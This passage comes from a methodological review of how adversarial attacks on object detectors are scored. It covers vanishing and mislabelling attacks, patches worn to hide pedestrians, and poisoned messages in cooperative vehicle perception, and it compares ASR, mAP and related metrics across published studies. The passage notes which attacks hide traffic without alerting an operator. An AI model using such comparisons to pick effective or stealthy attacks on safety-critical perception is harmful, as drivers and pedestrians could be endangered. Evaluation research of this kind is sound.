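Under the context-aware rule, this is a success because the wanted label is present and 0.4 is above 0.3. It would be a failure if the attacker had wanted a sofa. It is also a success under the semantic-contours rule, but only because the box fits too poorly. It is a failure under ShiftAttack's rule because the remaining box is not labelled "person", and under DPAttack's because a box of any kind counts against the attack. Under the electromagnetic rule, it is a success because the person is missing.

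The table adds three variations on the same picture and includes the localisation rule from *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, which counts an attack as successful when the best box with the correct class has an IoU below 0.5.

| Rule | Dog box, IoU 0.4 | Dog box, IoU 0.6 | Person box, IoU 0.4 | No box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware transfer, target "dog" | Success | Success | Failure | Failure |
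| Adversarial Semantic Contours | Success | Failure | Success | Success |
| *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, localisation | Success | Success | Success | Success |
| ShiftAttack | Failure | Failure | Probably success | Failure |
| DPAttack | Failure | Failure | Failure | Success |
| Electromagnetic injection | Success | Success | Probably success | Success |

The two "probably" entries depend on IoU thresholds that the descriptions leave out. No column has the same answer all the way down.

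*You Cannot Easily Catch Me* and ShiftAttack differ on whether a vanished box counts as a successful localisation attack. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* counts it, and acknowledges that DPatch and UPC-7P, two of the attacks it tests, succeed this way. In its example picture, the clean box has an IoU of 95.05 percent with the labelled person. One attack leaves a box at 49.98 percent, just below the 50 percent threshold for success, and DPatch leaves no person box. Both results count equally toward the success rate. ShiftAttack's rule would exclude DPatch's result because no misplaced box remains.

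The semantic-contours rule gives the oddest result for the dog box at 0.6. As written, it requires only a well-placed box with a high enough score, so the detector counts as having found the person even though it labeled the box "dog". The paper's code may check the class, but a reader implementing the rule from the text would not.

### The same formula with a different meaning

Papers that reuse a published definition may still count success differently. *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector* prints Chow and colleagues' vanishing formula with the inequality reversed and uses an IoU threshold of 0.5. Under that version, the dog box, with an IoU of 0.4, would count as a detection instead of a miss.

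In a picture of two people standing apart, the misprint can go unnoticed because both formulas can give the same success rate. If the attack removes only the box on the left-hand person, the correct formula counts that person as vanished and gives 50 percent. The printed formula also gives 50 percent, but it counts the right-hand person as vanished, because the remaining box fits them well, and the left-hand person as still detected, because that box has a low overlap with them.

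The paper also switches its reference, without comment, from the detector's boxes on clean images to ground-truth boxes. Even with the sign corrected, people the detector missed before the attack would therefore count as successes for the patch.

### Counting whole images

If an image counts as a success only when no boxes are left, an attack that removes most of the objects can still have a low success rate. Wu and colleagues report both the share of images with no boxes left and the share of boxes that remain. Their lightest grid-shaped patch removed 60.5 percent of Faster R-CNN's boxes but removed every box from only 15.3 percent of the images.

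They also report a competition score, which rises as the attack removes more boxes and changes fewer pixels. For Faster R-CNN, the best patch among the single shapes they tried is different under each of the three measures.

| Patch shape | Images cleared | Boxes left | Competition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 grid | 86.5% | 8.6% | 1076 |
| Larger star-like shape | 78.8% | 7.6% | 1203 |
| Smaller star-like shape | 65.4% | 12.3% | 1241 |

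The gap between 86.5 and 78.8 percent may come from only four images. The dataset has 1,000 images, but the success rates for the single shapes all match whole numbers of images out of 52, so the comparison may have used only 52.

The image-level blind degree (the share of images with any detection left) and the instance-level blind degree (the average number of detections per image) measure the same two things by what the detector still finds, so lower values mean a stronger attack. *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) uses both, counting only detections above a set confidence threshold. If the detector finds something in every clean image, DPAttack's success rate is 1 minus the image-level blind degree. The share of boxes left is the instance-level blind degree under attack divided by its value on clean images. This division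 is useful because the instance-level figure has no fixed scale. For example, an average of two detections per image shows a strong attack if the clean average was ten, but no effect if it was already two.

Neither version of the blind degree depends on a box's label or position. The picture with the dog box therefore has an image-level blind degree of 100 percent and an instance-level blind degree of 1, the same as before the attack. Detections of objects that aren't there raise both figures, and can make a detector that misses the real objects appear unaffected.

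The electromagnetic study has the opposite problem because it counts an attack as successful if it causes even one error. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested a standard Faster R-CNN on 94 pairs of street photos and 85 pairs of photos of street scenes shown on a monitor. The street photos had 123 missed objects and 29 false ones, and the attack success rate was 65.1 percent. The monitor photos had only 23 missed objects and 63 false ones, yet the success rate was higher, at 76.7 percent. Recall was 44.2 percent for the street photos and 78.3 percent for the monitor photos. The street errors were probably concentrated in fewer images, where additional missed cars did not raise the success rate.

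The team also manually removed errors that the attack had not caused. This keeps the detector's ordinary mistakes out of the count, but another team could judge the same errors differently. Counting only errors that do not occur in the clean photo of each pair would be easier to repeat.

### Tailored rules and a common metric

It is reasonable to judge an attack by its own aim. The context-aware paper avoids mAP because mAP covers every object and the attack targets only one. Its test images contain two to six objects, so a perfect attack on the victim could leave detection of the others unchanged. Winter and colleagues, who favour common metrics, accept that mAP sometimes fails to show an attack's specific effect. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that an attack with another aim may lower mAP only slightly.

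A success rule that fits the attacker's aim can leave out damage that matters to other people. In one of the context-aware paper's examples, the aim is to make a detector report a cow as a sofa. The older attack used for comparison leaves no detection near the cow, and the paper counts this as a failure, even though missing the cow is at least as dangerous for an approaching driver as reporting it as a sofa.

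The rule also doesn't count side effects. The context-aware attack can relabel or invent up to five other objects to make the wrong label more plausible. In the cow example, it also turns a person and a second cow into chairs. The success rate would be the same if the attack had changed only the first cow, although the detector's output would then be much closer to the truth.

The practical solution is to keep the tailored success rate, state its rule in full and report a common metric next to it. mAP is the obvious candidate because many papers already use it, though it combines several kinds of error. Winter and colleagues instead propose separate measures for location errors and class errors, which would distinguish a person given the wrong label from one detected in the wrong place.

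Stating the rule for counting success takes a sentence or two, so the gaps in the definitions above are hard to excuse. The context-aware, DPAttack and electromagnetic papers give no value for the confidence threshold in their definitions, although changing that threshold alone can turn a failed vanishing attack into a complete success. Authors could also publish the detector's boxes, labels and scores for each clean and attacked image, down to a low confidence threshold. Other researchers could then apply any of these rules to the same results without running the attack again.

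## Digital comparisons that score the same attacks with several metrics

Researchers can also avoid mismatched rules by running several attacks on the same detectors and scoring them all the same way. Chow et al. did this in 2020, and Nguyen et al. and Winter et al. later did it with newer attacks and detectors. All three teams altered image files instead of real scenes, so differences in lighting or camera angle could not affect the comparison.

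### Near-zero mAP for very different failures

Chow and colleagues tested their own untargeted attack, TOG, and three earlier ones, DAG, RAP and UEA, on Faster R-CNN. They then ran YOLOv3 on the images made to fool Faster R-CNN, to see whether the attacks also worked on it. The last column gives the structural similarity (SSIM) between each altered image and its original, which equals 1 when the two are identical.

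| Attack made on Faster R-CNN | mAP on Faster R-CNN | mAP on YOLOv3 | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.37 | 83.43 | 1 |
| TOG | 2.64 | 79.47 | 0.862 |
| DAG | 3.56 | 81.21 | 0.999 |
| RAP | 4.78 | 81.80 | 0.994 |
| UEA | 18.07 | 51.92 | 0.652 |

UEA is the weakest attack on Faster R-CNN but the only one that seriously degrades YOLOv3's performance. Chow and colleagues attribute this to how heavily it distorts the image, which also makes it the easiest of the four attacks to notice.

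TOG also has versions that each aim to cause a particular failure. On YOLOv3, the vanishing version lowered mAP from 83.43 to 0.32, the fabrication version lowered it to 0.25, and two mislabelling versions lowered it to 3.15 and 2.80. On a smaller YOLOv3, every attack pushed AP close to zero for every class. Neither mAP nor per-class AP therefore shows whether the detector missed real objects or reported objects that weren't there.

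Counting boxes distinguished the types of attack. Chow and colleagues plotted the number of detected objects against the confidence threshold for three detectors. The vanishing attack lowered the number at every threshold, the fabrication attack raised it sharply, and the mislabelling attacks left it almost unchanged. Counting boxes takes one line of code but, like the fabrication ASR, it misses an attack that removes as many boxes as it adds.

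The paper reports attack success rate (ASR) only for its two mislabelling attacks, so the near-zero mAP of the other two can't be compared with a success rate. One mislabelling attack targets the wrong class that the detector considers most likely, and the other targets the one it considers least likely. The least-likely attack had an ASR below 80 percent because many objects got a wrong label other than the target. This happened less often with the most-likely attack, so its ASR was probably higher. However, the least-likely attack left a lower mAP in all six tests, with the largest gap on the COCO dataset (0.76 against 5.43). The two metrics can rank the attacks differently because any wrong label lowers mAP, while ASR counts only the target label.

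### Separating location errors from class errors

Winter and colleagues tested four recent attacks on seven COCO-trained detectors, using the VOC2007 test set and an IoU threshold of 0.5. EBAD and the context-aware transfer attack are designed to cause wrong labels, OSFD to cause errors of any kind, and PhantomSponges to cause detections of nonexistent objects. They did not include a pure vanishing attack because they found no recent one with published code.

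Besides mAP, they used two metrics adapted from earlier work on detector errors:

- **Localisation AP** is AP with all classes merged into one. A box on a dog counts as correct even if its label is "cat".
- **Classification success ratio** is the share of labelled objects that the detector both located and labelled correctly. For each object, the evaluator takes the highest-scoring box that meets the IoU threshold and checks its class.

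Classification success ratio = correctly located and labelled objects / all labelled objects

Winter and colleagues describe this ratio as equivalent to recall pooled over all classes, but the match isn't exact when an object has two well-placed boxes. If a box labelled "cat" scores 0.8 and a box labelled "dog" scores 0.7 on the same dog, ordinary recall can count the dog as found, while the success ratio counts the dog as an error.

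They also describe the ratio as independent of localisation failures, but a missed object lowers it as much as a mislabelled one, so the two metrics need to be read together. Suppose a detector finds and correctly labels all 100 objects in a test set, with no false boxes, and three attacks each cause one kind of failure.

| Effect of the attack | Localisation AP | Classification success ratio |
|---|---|---|
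| Removes 40 boxes | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gives 40 boxes a wrong label | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Adds 100 false boxes on empty background, ranked above all the correct ones | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each type of failure here produces its own pattern of scores, but real attacks cause a mix of failures, as in the results for YOLOv3. The table gives each score in percent, with the relative drop from the clean score in brackets.

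| Attack | mAP | Localisation AP | Classification success ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| EBAD | 19.3 (−74.5%) | 64.1 (−19.5%) | 42.0 (−51.0%) |
| Context-aware transfer | 6.0 (−92.1%) | 38.1 (−52.1%) | 27.6 (−67.8%) |
| OSFD | 6.6 (−91.3%) | 5.2 (−93.5%) | 25.6 (−70.2%) |
| PhantomSponges | 63.7 (−16.0%) | 71.6 (−10.1%) | 76.0 (−11.4%) |

Under EBAD, YOLOv3 still puts boxes on most objects but gives many of them the wrong label, which is what the attack was designed to achieve. A reader who saw only the mAP would conclude that the detector had lost three quarters of its ability to find objects.

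The context-aware attack and OSFD result in nearly the same mAP and similar success ratios, but localisation AP is 38.1 under the context-aware attack and 5.2 under OSFD. The context-aware attack leaves many usable boxes with wrong labels, so software that only has to detect obstacles, such as an emergency braking system, could still use part of the detector's output.

OSFD's two scores also show that it does more than make objects vanish. A success ratio of 25.6 percent means at least that share of objects still had a well-placed box. If localisation AP was calculated from the same boxes, its curve reached a recall of at least 0.256. With an AP of only 0.052, precision over that part of the curve averaged at most 0.052/0.256, or about 0.20, so false, duplicate or misplaced boxes must have outnumbered the good ones by about four to one.

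On YOLOv3, PhantomSponges lowered the success ratio slightly more than localisation AP, the reverse of what is expected from a fabrication attack. Localisation AP fell more, as expected, on Faster R-CNN (11.4 percent, against 10.0 for the success ratio) and more clearly on DETR (12.5 against 8.3). PhantomSponges is the mildest of the four attacks on YOLOv3 by all three metrics. But it is designed to flood the detector with extra boxes and slow it down, and none of these metrics counts boxes or measures time. According to Winter and colleagues' own survey, the paper that introduced PhantomSponges reported the number of created objects, the processing time and recall, which suit the attack much better.

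The published rows for FCOS and Mask R-CNN are unusable. They have identical values for both new metrics under every attack, although the two detectors' mAP results differ widely. This is apparently a copying error.

### Uses of the two metrics

The separate scores are also useful for judging a defence. Winter and colleagues retrained YOLOv3 on ordinary VOC images with no attacks in them. Against EBAD at a milder setting, mAP more than doubled, from 22.0 to 48.7. Localisation AP rose only from 64.7 to 65.6, while the success ratio rose from 42.1 to 60.9, so nearly all the improvement came from labelling objects more accurately. Winter and colleagues explain that the new training images resembled the test images more closely. If they reused attacked images made for the original detector, part of the gain may also have come from the attack being less effective against the retrained one.

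The same retraining did little against OSFD. It raised mAP slightly, from 6.6 to 8.3, but the success ratio fell from 25.6 to 22.3, which is a worse result for the defence.

DINO, a recent transformer-based detector, held up best. The worst result came from OSFD images made on Mask R-CNN, which cut DINO's mAP by 40.2 percent, from 89.6 to about 54. But DINO's success ratio fell only from 96.9 to about 79 percent, so it still located and labelled four objects in five. Much of the lost mAP must have come from false boxes or a worse ranking. (The paper's text gives 27.3 percent as the largest drop under OSFD, but that figure is for the images made on YOLOv3.)

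An attack's damage also has to be weighed against its visibility. Raising EBAD's limit on pixel changes from 10 to 50, on a scale of 0 to 255, lowered YOLOv3's mAP only from 22.0 to 18.1 and the other two metrics by less than a point. But LPIPS, a measure of visible difference based on a neural network, rose from 0.11 to 0.62, and the pictures looked badly distorted. Attacks compared at equal pixel limits may also not be equally visible. OSFD had the smallest maximum pixel change of any attack, 7, but its LPIPS was 0.19, higher than EBAD's at a limit of 10.

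### The same attack in a different setup

Winter and colleagues considered including TOG in their benchmark but dropped it after a preliminary test. They took images made to fool the YOLOv3 supplied with TOG and tested them on another YOLOv3, from the MMDetection toolkit.

| TOG version | mAP on TOG's YOLOv3 | mAP on MMDetection's YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.72 | 75.84 |
| Untargeted | 1.88 | 59.47 |
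| Vanishing | 17.22 | 66.87 |
| Fabrication | 37.09 | 68.15 |
| Mislabelling, most likely class | 20.53 | 70.24 |
| Mislabelling, least likely class | 16.44 | 69.68 |

Although the two detectors share a name and a design and have similar clean scores, the mAP of 1.88 reported for YOLOv3 does not hold for YOLOv3 in general.

Even the column for TOG's own detector differs from the original results. The fabrication attack left an mAP of 37.09 in this comparison, but only 0.25 in the tests by Chow and colleagues. Their YOLOv3 also had a higher clean score, 83.43, so the two teams may have used different weights or settings.

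A third test of TOG produced a different result from the first two. Nguyen and colleagues rewrote the attack for MMDetection and generated the images using the same detector they tested. They used ten rounds of refinement, as Chow and colleagues did, and allowed slightly larger pixel changes. On COCO images, untargeted TOG lowered YOLOv3's mAP from 52.80 to 21.70, whereas Chow and colleagues had lowered it from 54.16 to 3.52. The size of this difference suggests that the rewritten attack behaves differently from the original, as Nguyen and colleagues warn it may.

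Resizing an attacked image can remove most of an attack's effect. AFOG, a recent attack designed for transformer-based detectors, resizes each image before altering it. DETR's mAP was 80.3 on clean images and 13.23 on attacked images at that size, a drop of 84 percent. When Winter and colleagues returned the attacked images to their original size, mAP was 66.56, a drop of 17 percent. They therefore left AFOG out of the benchmark.

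Chow and colleagues had found the same weakness in RAP. It lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP to 4.78 at an input size of 600 × 600 pixels, the size it was made for, but mAP stayed above 50 at all five other sizes they tried. TOG transferred better to larger sizes, lowering mAP to 6.84 at 700 × 700 and 3.86 at 800 × 800, but mAP was 50.15 at 300 × 300. Cameras and detection software routinely resize images, so a result at one size is closer to an upper limit on an attack's damage than to an estimate of it.

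### The percentage drop in mAP

Clean scores vary between detectors, so Nguyen and colleagues report how much of the clean mAP an attack removes:

Percentage drop = (1 − mAP under attack / clean mAP) × 100

The attacks were tested on 5,000 COCO images. The table gives the mAP values reported after ten rounds of refinement and the percentage drops recalculated from those values.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN, mAP | Drop | YOLOv3, mAP | Drop |
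|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | | 52.8 | |
| DPatch | 54.4 | 6.4% | 50.7 | 4.0% |
| Context-aware transfer | 48.4 | 16.7% | 44.3 | 16.1% |
| DPAttack | 46.5 | 20.0% | 45.0 | 14.8% |
| EBAD, made on the tested detector | 45.1 | 22.4% | 41.2 | 22.0% |
| TOG, fabrication | 45.0 | 22.5% | 38.3 | 27.5% |
| TOG, vanishing | 40.2 | 30.8% | 32.1 | 39.2% |
| TOG, untargeted | 25.8 | 55.6% | 21.7 | 58.9% |

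Three of the recalculated drops differ from the published ones. The paper gives 14.77 percent for the fabrication attack on Faster R-CNN, which is what the formula produces with YOLOv3's clean score instead of Faster R-CNN's. It gives 22.68 percent for DPAttack on YOLOv3, where the recalculated drop is 14.8, and 60.22 percent for untargeted TOG on YOLOv3, where it is 58.9. If the mAP values are right, correcting the first two errors changes the ranking. The fabrication attack moves from below the context-aware attack to level with EBAD, and DPAttack on YOLOv3 moves from above EBAD to below the context-aware attack. A normalised drop depends on the clean score, so readers can check it only if the paper prints both.

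Normalising can also reverse the order of two detectors. Under untargeted TOG, Faster R-CNN lost 32.3 points of mAP and YOLOv3 lost 31.1, but YOLOv3 lost a larger percentage because it started with a lower mAP. A fall from 80 to 40 and a fall from 20 to 10 both count as a 50% loss. That is suitable for measuring the share of a detector's performance that an attack destroyed, but someone choosing a detector needs to know how much performance is left.

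The ten-round limit also affects the results. DPatch normally uses at least 1,000 rounds, so its small drop in mAP mainly shows that it is slow. EBAD's drop on Faster R-CNN shrank from 24.3 percent after one round to 22.4 percent after ten. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that EBAD optimises for wrong labels, not for low mAP. They also found that its average pixel change shrank over the rounds, making the attack harder to see.

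Random noise provides a baseline for these percentages. When Nguyen and colleagues added noise with the same pixel limit as the attacks, Faster R-CNN lost 5.9 percent of its mAP. Grounding DINO, a detector that takes text prompts, lost 2.9 percent to noise and 5.8 percent to EBAD images made on other detectors. About half of the EBAD drop may therefore have little to do with the attack's design.

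Comparing an attack with random noise can also reveal that the attack is badly configured. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* studies cooperative perception, in which vehicles and roadside units share processed sensor data to detect objects hidden from their own sensors. In its tests, one malicious participant alters its messages to make a receiving car miss objects. On a system called HEAL, random noise lowered AP from 0.866 to 0.744. A standard attack with the settings used in earlier work lowered it only to 0.822, less than noise did. Without the noise result, HEAL could easily have seemed robust. With better settings, the same attack lowered AP to 0.373.

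### Results split by object group

An overall score can also hide which objects an attack affects. Nguyen and colleagues split their results by size, counting objects under 32 × 32 pixels as small and those over 96 × 96 as large. The table shows percentage drops in mAP for EBAD images made with Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3.

| Detector | All objects | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 27.7% | 37.3% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
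| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 21.6% | 20.8% | 17.7% | 22.4% |
| DETR | 16.6% | 28.0% | 17.6% | 17.5% |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 4.1% | 11.9% | 5.5% | 1.5% |

Grounding DINO lost very little of its score overall, but the share it lost on small objects was eight times the share it lost on large ones. A distant pedestrian is a small object, so the overall figure would be a poor way to judge the detector for use in a car.

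The three size columns can be compared with each other but not with the "all objects" column. They average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, while "all objects" uses a threshold of 0.5. The overall figure is therefore not an average of the size figures, and DETR's overall drop is smaller than its drop in any size group. The attack apparently also made boxes fit less well, since the drops are larger when stricter thresholds are included.

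Nguyen and colleagues conclude that small objects are more vulnerable. Most of their results fit this, though YOLOv3 lost slightly more on large objects. Part of the pattern may come from expressing each loss as a percentage of the original AP. Detectors usually have lower AP on small objects, so the same loss in points becomes a larger percentage. If AP fell from 20 to 15 on small objects and from 60 to 55 on large ones, the drops would be 25 and about 8 percent. Small objects may also be more sensitive to any disturbance, which can't be checked because the paper reports the effect of noise only for all sizes together.

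In cooperative perception, it is important to distinguish objects by which participants can see them. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* reports removal success, the share of previously detected objects that the attack hides, for all objects and separately for those that only the receiving car's own sensors can see. The next table compares HetPoison, the attack the paper introduces, with two existing methods on simulated driving scenes. HEAL and UniTrans are two of the systems for combining shared data.

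| System and attack | AP | Removed, all objects | Removed, seen only by the receiving car | False positives per frame, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEAL, Adam-PGD | 0.277 | 54.8% | 23.7% | 4.2 → 9.4 |
| HEAL, HetPoison | 0.200 | 75.7% | 38.9% | 4.1 → 2.5 |
| UniTrans, sign-PGD | 0.288 | 50.4% | 56.3% | 5.3 → 11.2 |
| UniTrans, Adam-PGD | 0.062 | 77.9% | 63.9% | 5.3 → 31.7 |
| UniTrans, HetPoison | 0.128 | 75.2% | 32.3% | 5.3 → 55.1 |

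On UniTrans, HetPoison removes far more objects than sign-PGD overall but far fewer of those that only the receiving car can see. Losing those objects is arguably more worrying, because the attacker makes the car miss something in plain view of its own sensors.

The overall ranking therefore depends on the mix of objects in the test set. If a fifth of the objects were visible only to the receiving car, the reported overall rates imply that HetPoison removed about 86 percent of the remaining objects and sign-PGD about 49 percent. With the same attacks and the same removal rates for each group, sign-PGD would remove more objects overall in any test set where more than about 61 percent were visible only to the receiving car.

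Some groups of objects are also so easy to hide that they show little difference between attacks. On recorded real-world driving data, every attack hid 80 to 100 percent of the objects that only the malicious participant could see, since the participant only had to suppress its own evidence. A test set full of such objects would make all the attacks look similarly strong.

### Missed objects and false alarms together

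The two attacks have fairly similar AP values for HEAL, 0.277 and 0.200, but they cause different errors. Under Adam-PGD, the car still detected 40 percent of objects, but false boxes more than doubled, to 9.4 per frame. Under HetPoison, it detected only 22 percent, with fewer false boxes than on clean data. Adam-PGD might make the car brake for no reason, and an operator would probably notice. HetPoison removes most of the traffic from the output without adding false boxes that could alert the operator.

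The radar study, *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, avoids this loss of detail by reporting both the false negative rate and the number of false positives per image.

*From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* counts HetPoison's low number of false boxes among its strengths, because stray boxes could give an attack away. At the attack strength in the table, this holds for three of the five systems tested. On UniTrans, false boxes rose from 5.3 to 55.1 per frame, the highest figure for any attack in the comparison. AP does not reflect this increase. Adam-PGD left 20 percent of objects detected on UniTrans, close to HetPoison's 22 percent, and produced far fewer false boxes, yet its AP was half as high. HetPoison's false boxes must mostly have ranked below the correct ones, where they lower AP only slightly but would still reach the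 car's planning software if they passed the confidence threshold.

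## Adversarial patches on people and when a partial detection counts as a miss

The best-known attack on a detector is a printed patch worn on the chest to hide the wearer. Often the patch only partly works, and the detector still returns a box that covers just the head and shoulders or just the patch, or it returns several small boxes instead of one large one. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, all these people count as missed, as does a pedestrian whose box covers only 45 percent of the body.

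Cao, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* that counting partial detections as misses makes attacks look stronger than they are, because a car would still brake. Liang and colleagues think some partial detections may be worse than no detection.

### Practical attack success rate

Fragmented and undersized boxes lower mAP because each counts as a false positive while the person counts as missed. In example pictures from Cao and colleagues, mAP is close to zero even though every person has at least one box. Cao and colleagues see no real danger in these cases because they expect a car to slow down or stop for the "smaller" pedestrian. Their ordinary ASR is 1 minus the share of people with a true positive, so extra false boxes don't affect it, but a person with an undersized box still counts as missed.

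They therefore propose a practical ASR. Let G(x) be the detector's boxes around people in a clean image x, B(x′) its boxes in x′, the same image with patches, and T the number of images in which it detects at least one person before the attack.

A person g in G(x) counts as hidden if IoU(g, b) = 0 for every b in B(x′)

Practical ASR = (1 / T) × Σₓ 1[at least one person in x is hidden]

This changes ordinary ASR in two ways that usually have opposite effects. A person counts as hidden only if no box touches them, which is much stricter than requiring an IoU below 0.5. But the whole image counts as a success if even one person is hidden, which is looser when an image shows several people.

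Suppose a patch leaves a fifth of people with no box and another fifth with a box whose IoU is below 0.5. Ordinary ASR is then 40 percent. If each person's outcome is independent, practical ASR depends on how many people each image shows.

| People per image | ASR | Practical ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 40% | 36% |
| 3 | 40% | 49% |
| 5 | 40% | 67% |

### The new metric on published results

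Cao and colleagues compared T-SEA, an earlier patch attack, with their own attack, P³A. They made each patch on one detector and tested it on eight, averaging the results over eight datasets that played no part in making the patches. These are four of the results, in percent:

| Patch | Made on | Tested on | ASR | Practical ASR | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | 52.28 | 36.16 | 32.22 |
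| T-SEA | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | 39.58 | 45.65 | 59.81 |
| T-SEA | YOLOv3-tiny | YOLOv3-tiny | 85.28 | 80.09 | 10.83 |
| P³A | YOLOv3-tiny | YOLOv3-tiny | 92.09 | 75.34 | 3.21 |

The first row fits their argument. Practical ASR is 16 points lower than ASR, so many of the people counted as missed probably still had a box touching them.

In the second row, practical ASR is 6 points higher than ASR. Images of one person cannot cause this, because a person whom no box touches also has no box above an IoU of 0.5, so the increase must come from images with several people. Practical ASR is higher than ASR in 67 of the 128 results in this comparison, even though it is meant to correct overestimates.

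On YOLOv3-tiny, P³A is stronger than T-SEA by ASR and mAP but weaker by practical ASR. P³A may have left more people with a badly fitting box, or the people it hid may have been concentrated in fewer images. The published figures can't separate these explanations, because practical ASR differs from ASR in both the overlap rule and the unit counted. Reporting the share of people whom no box touches would isolate the effect of the overlap rule and would need no new data.

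In the main comparison, 2 of 64 pairs of results reverse. Reversals are more frequent on INRIA and COCO, two sets of everyday photographs that the paper reports separately, where they occur in 5 of 16 pairs. With patches made on YOLOv4 and tested on INRIA, replacing T-SEA with P³A raised ASR from 41.42 to 54.59 percent but lowered practical ASR from 23.27 to 17.36 percent. With P³A, more than half of the people counted as missed, yet fewer than a fifth of the images contained a person whom no box touched. This is probably the paper's clearest support for the claim about overestimation.

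### Problems with requiring zero overlap

The strict overlap rule can count a person as detected when the detector has not found them. If two people stand close together and the detector finds only one, that person's box may overlap the other person. IoU is then above zero for both, so the attack counts as a failure. The definition also has no class check, so as written, a box on a parked car behind a pedestrian would count as a detection of the pedestrian. The paper's code may exclude such boxes.

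Counting by image also gives a missed pedestrian on a distant pavement the same weight as one in the car's path. Cao and colleagues justify the method by saying that missing one critical pedestrian, near the car or in its path, may be enough to prevent it from stopping. They also appeal to regulations that tolerate no failure, and quote a line about a 100 percent pass rate in US tests of automatic emergency braking, but the footnote cites a testing company's website, not the regulation. A braking test concerns whether the car responds in time, and zero overlap is only a guess at when it would.

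Other studies use very different thresholds. *DisPatch* (2025), which tests defences against patches, counts a person as hidden unless some box has both a confidence score above 0.9 and an IoU above 0.5, so a perfectly placed box with a score of 0.85 still counts as a successful attack. For patches that make a detector report objects that aren't there, *APRICOT* (2019) accepts boxes with an IoU as low as 0.10 with the patch, because such patches sometimes produce many small, overlapping boxes. Small boxes are therefore evidence that this kind of attack succeeded, although practical ASR treats them as evidence of failure in another kind.

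### How many misses are partial detections

Measuring ASR at several IoU thresholds shows how much of it comes from partial boxes, without changing the unit. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) did this in *AdvSerial*, using computer-rendered pedestrians in patterned clothes set against roadside camera footage. All the adversarial patterns in the table came from attacks on YOLOv2.

| Pattern | YOLOv2, IoU 0.1 | YOLOv2, IoU 0.5 | Faster R-CNN, IoU 0.1 | Faster R-CNN, IoU 0.5 |
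|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 12.76% | 13.33% | 4.76% | 5.90% |
| T-SEA | 45.52% | 46.29% | 18.48% | 22.86% |
| AdvReal | 53.90% | 54.10% | 22.10% | 30.29% |
| AdvSerial | 89.71% | 89.71% | 76.62% | 79.24% |

The difference in ASR between the two thresholds is the share of people whose best box has an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5. For T-SEA on YOLOv2, these people make up about 2 percent of the misses at 0.5. On Faster R-CNN, they make up 19 percent for T-SEA and 27 percent for AdvReal, but 3 percent for AdvSerial. Partial boxes can therefore inflate ASR, by an amount that depends on the detector and the pattern. The true share may be somewhat higher, because some people may have had boxes with an IoU below 0.1, which practical ASR would still accept.

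YOLOv2 missed 13.33 percent of the people wearing plain grey clothes, which have no adversarial pattern. It missed 16.95 percent of those in white clothes and 14.29 percent of those in random noise patterns, so the choice of control changes the baseline by a few percentage points.

### The grey-square control and conditional ASR

Cao and colleagues found a similar baseline. Without a patch, practical ASR is 0, because each person's clean box serves as the reference. With a patch of random noise, it was between 16 and 23 percent, depending on the detector. AdvPatch, one of the earlier attacks they tested, did little better than noise on YOLOv4, with a practical ASR of 19.47 percent compared with 18.22 percent.

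Liang and colleagues build such a control into their metric with the plain grey square that takes the place of the patch. Let G be the set of images in which the model still finds the person behind the grey square, with an IoU of at least t. For each image i in G, let fᵢ equal 1 if the model's box on the adversarial version falls below t or there is no box, and 0 otherwise. Conditional ASR is then:

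Conditional ASR = Σ fᵢ / |G|, summed over the images in G

Suppose the grey square alone hides half the people in a test set, and the adversarial patch hides those same people plus 60 percent of the rest. Ordinary ASR is then 80 percent, which includes people whom any covering would hide. Subtracting the grey square's 50 percent leaves 30 percent, which understates the pattern's effect because only half the people were still detected with the grey square. Conditional ASR is measured on that half alone and is 60 percent.

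The grey square can also harm a detector that draws tight boxes more than one that draws loose boxes. According to Liang and colleagues, a tight box loses overlap once something covers the middle of the person, while a loose one can stay above the threshold. Without the control, a test would penalise the detector for drawing tight boxes.

A similar correction is possible for other studies that report a control. If r is the rate with a harmless patch and a is the rate with the adversarial one, and every success with the harmless patch remains a success with the adversarial one, then:

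Conditional ASR = (a − r) / (1 − r)

Cao and colleagues report an ASR of 32.41 percent for the T-SEA patch made on YOLOv2 and tested on Faster R-CNN, compared with 17.04 percent for random noise. Practical ASR was 26.03 percent for the patch and 23.07 percent for noise. Correcting for the noise rate gives 18.5 percent for ASR but only 3.8 percent for practical ASR. mAP fell from 82.50 with noise to 53.39 with T-SEA, which looks like substantial damage. The corrected figures support the claim of overestimation better than the raw ones do, at least for this pair of detectors.

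### What conditioning costs

Liang and colleagues tested eleven models: three detectors with fixed classes, three detectors that take the class as text, and five vision-language models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. They trained a separate patch for each model, with full access to that model. The main test used 331 images held out from patch training, and a further test used 999 street scenes from Waymo. Every image shows exactly one person, so counting people and counting images give the same result. The patch was half as wide as the shorter side of the person's box. The team pasted all the patches in digitally and photographed no printed ones, although the paper's title mentions physical robustness.

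G differs between models. On Waymo, it contained only 305 images for InternVL3-2B and 366 for MiniCPM-V 4.6, and a smaller set makes the result less certain. InternVL3-2B's conditional ASR of 35.4 percent corresponds to about 108 of the 305 images, with a 95 percent margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points either way.

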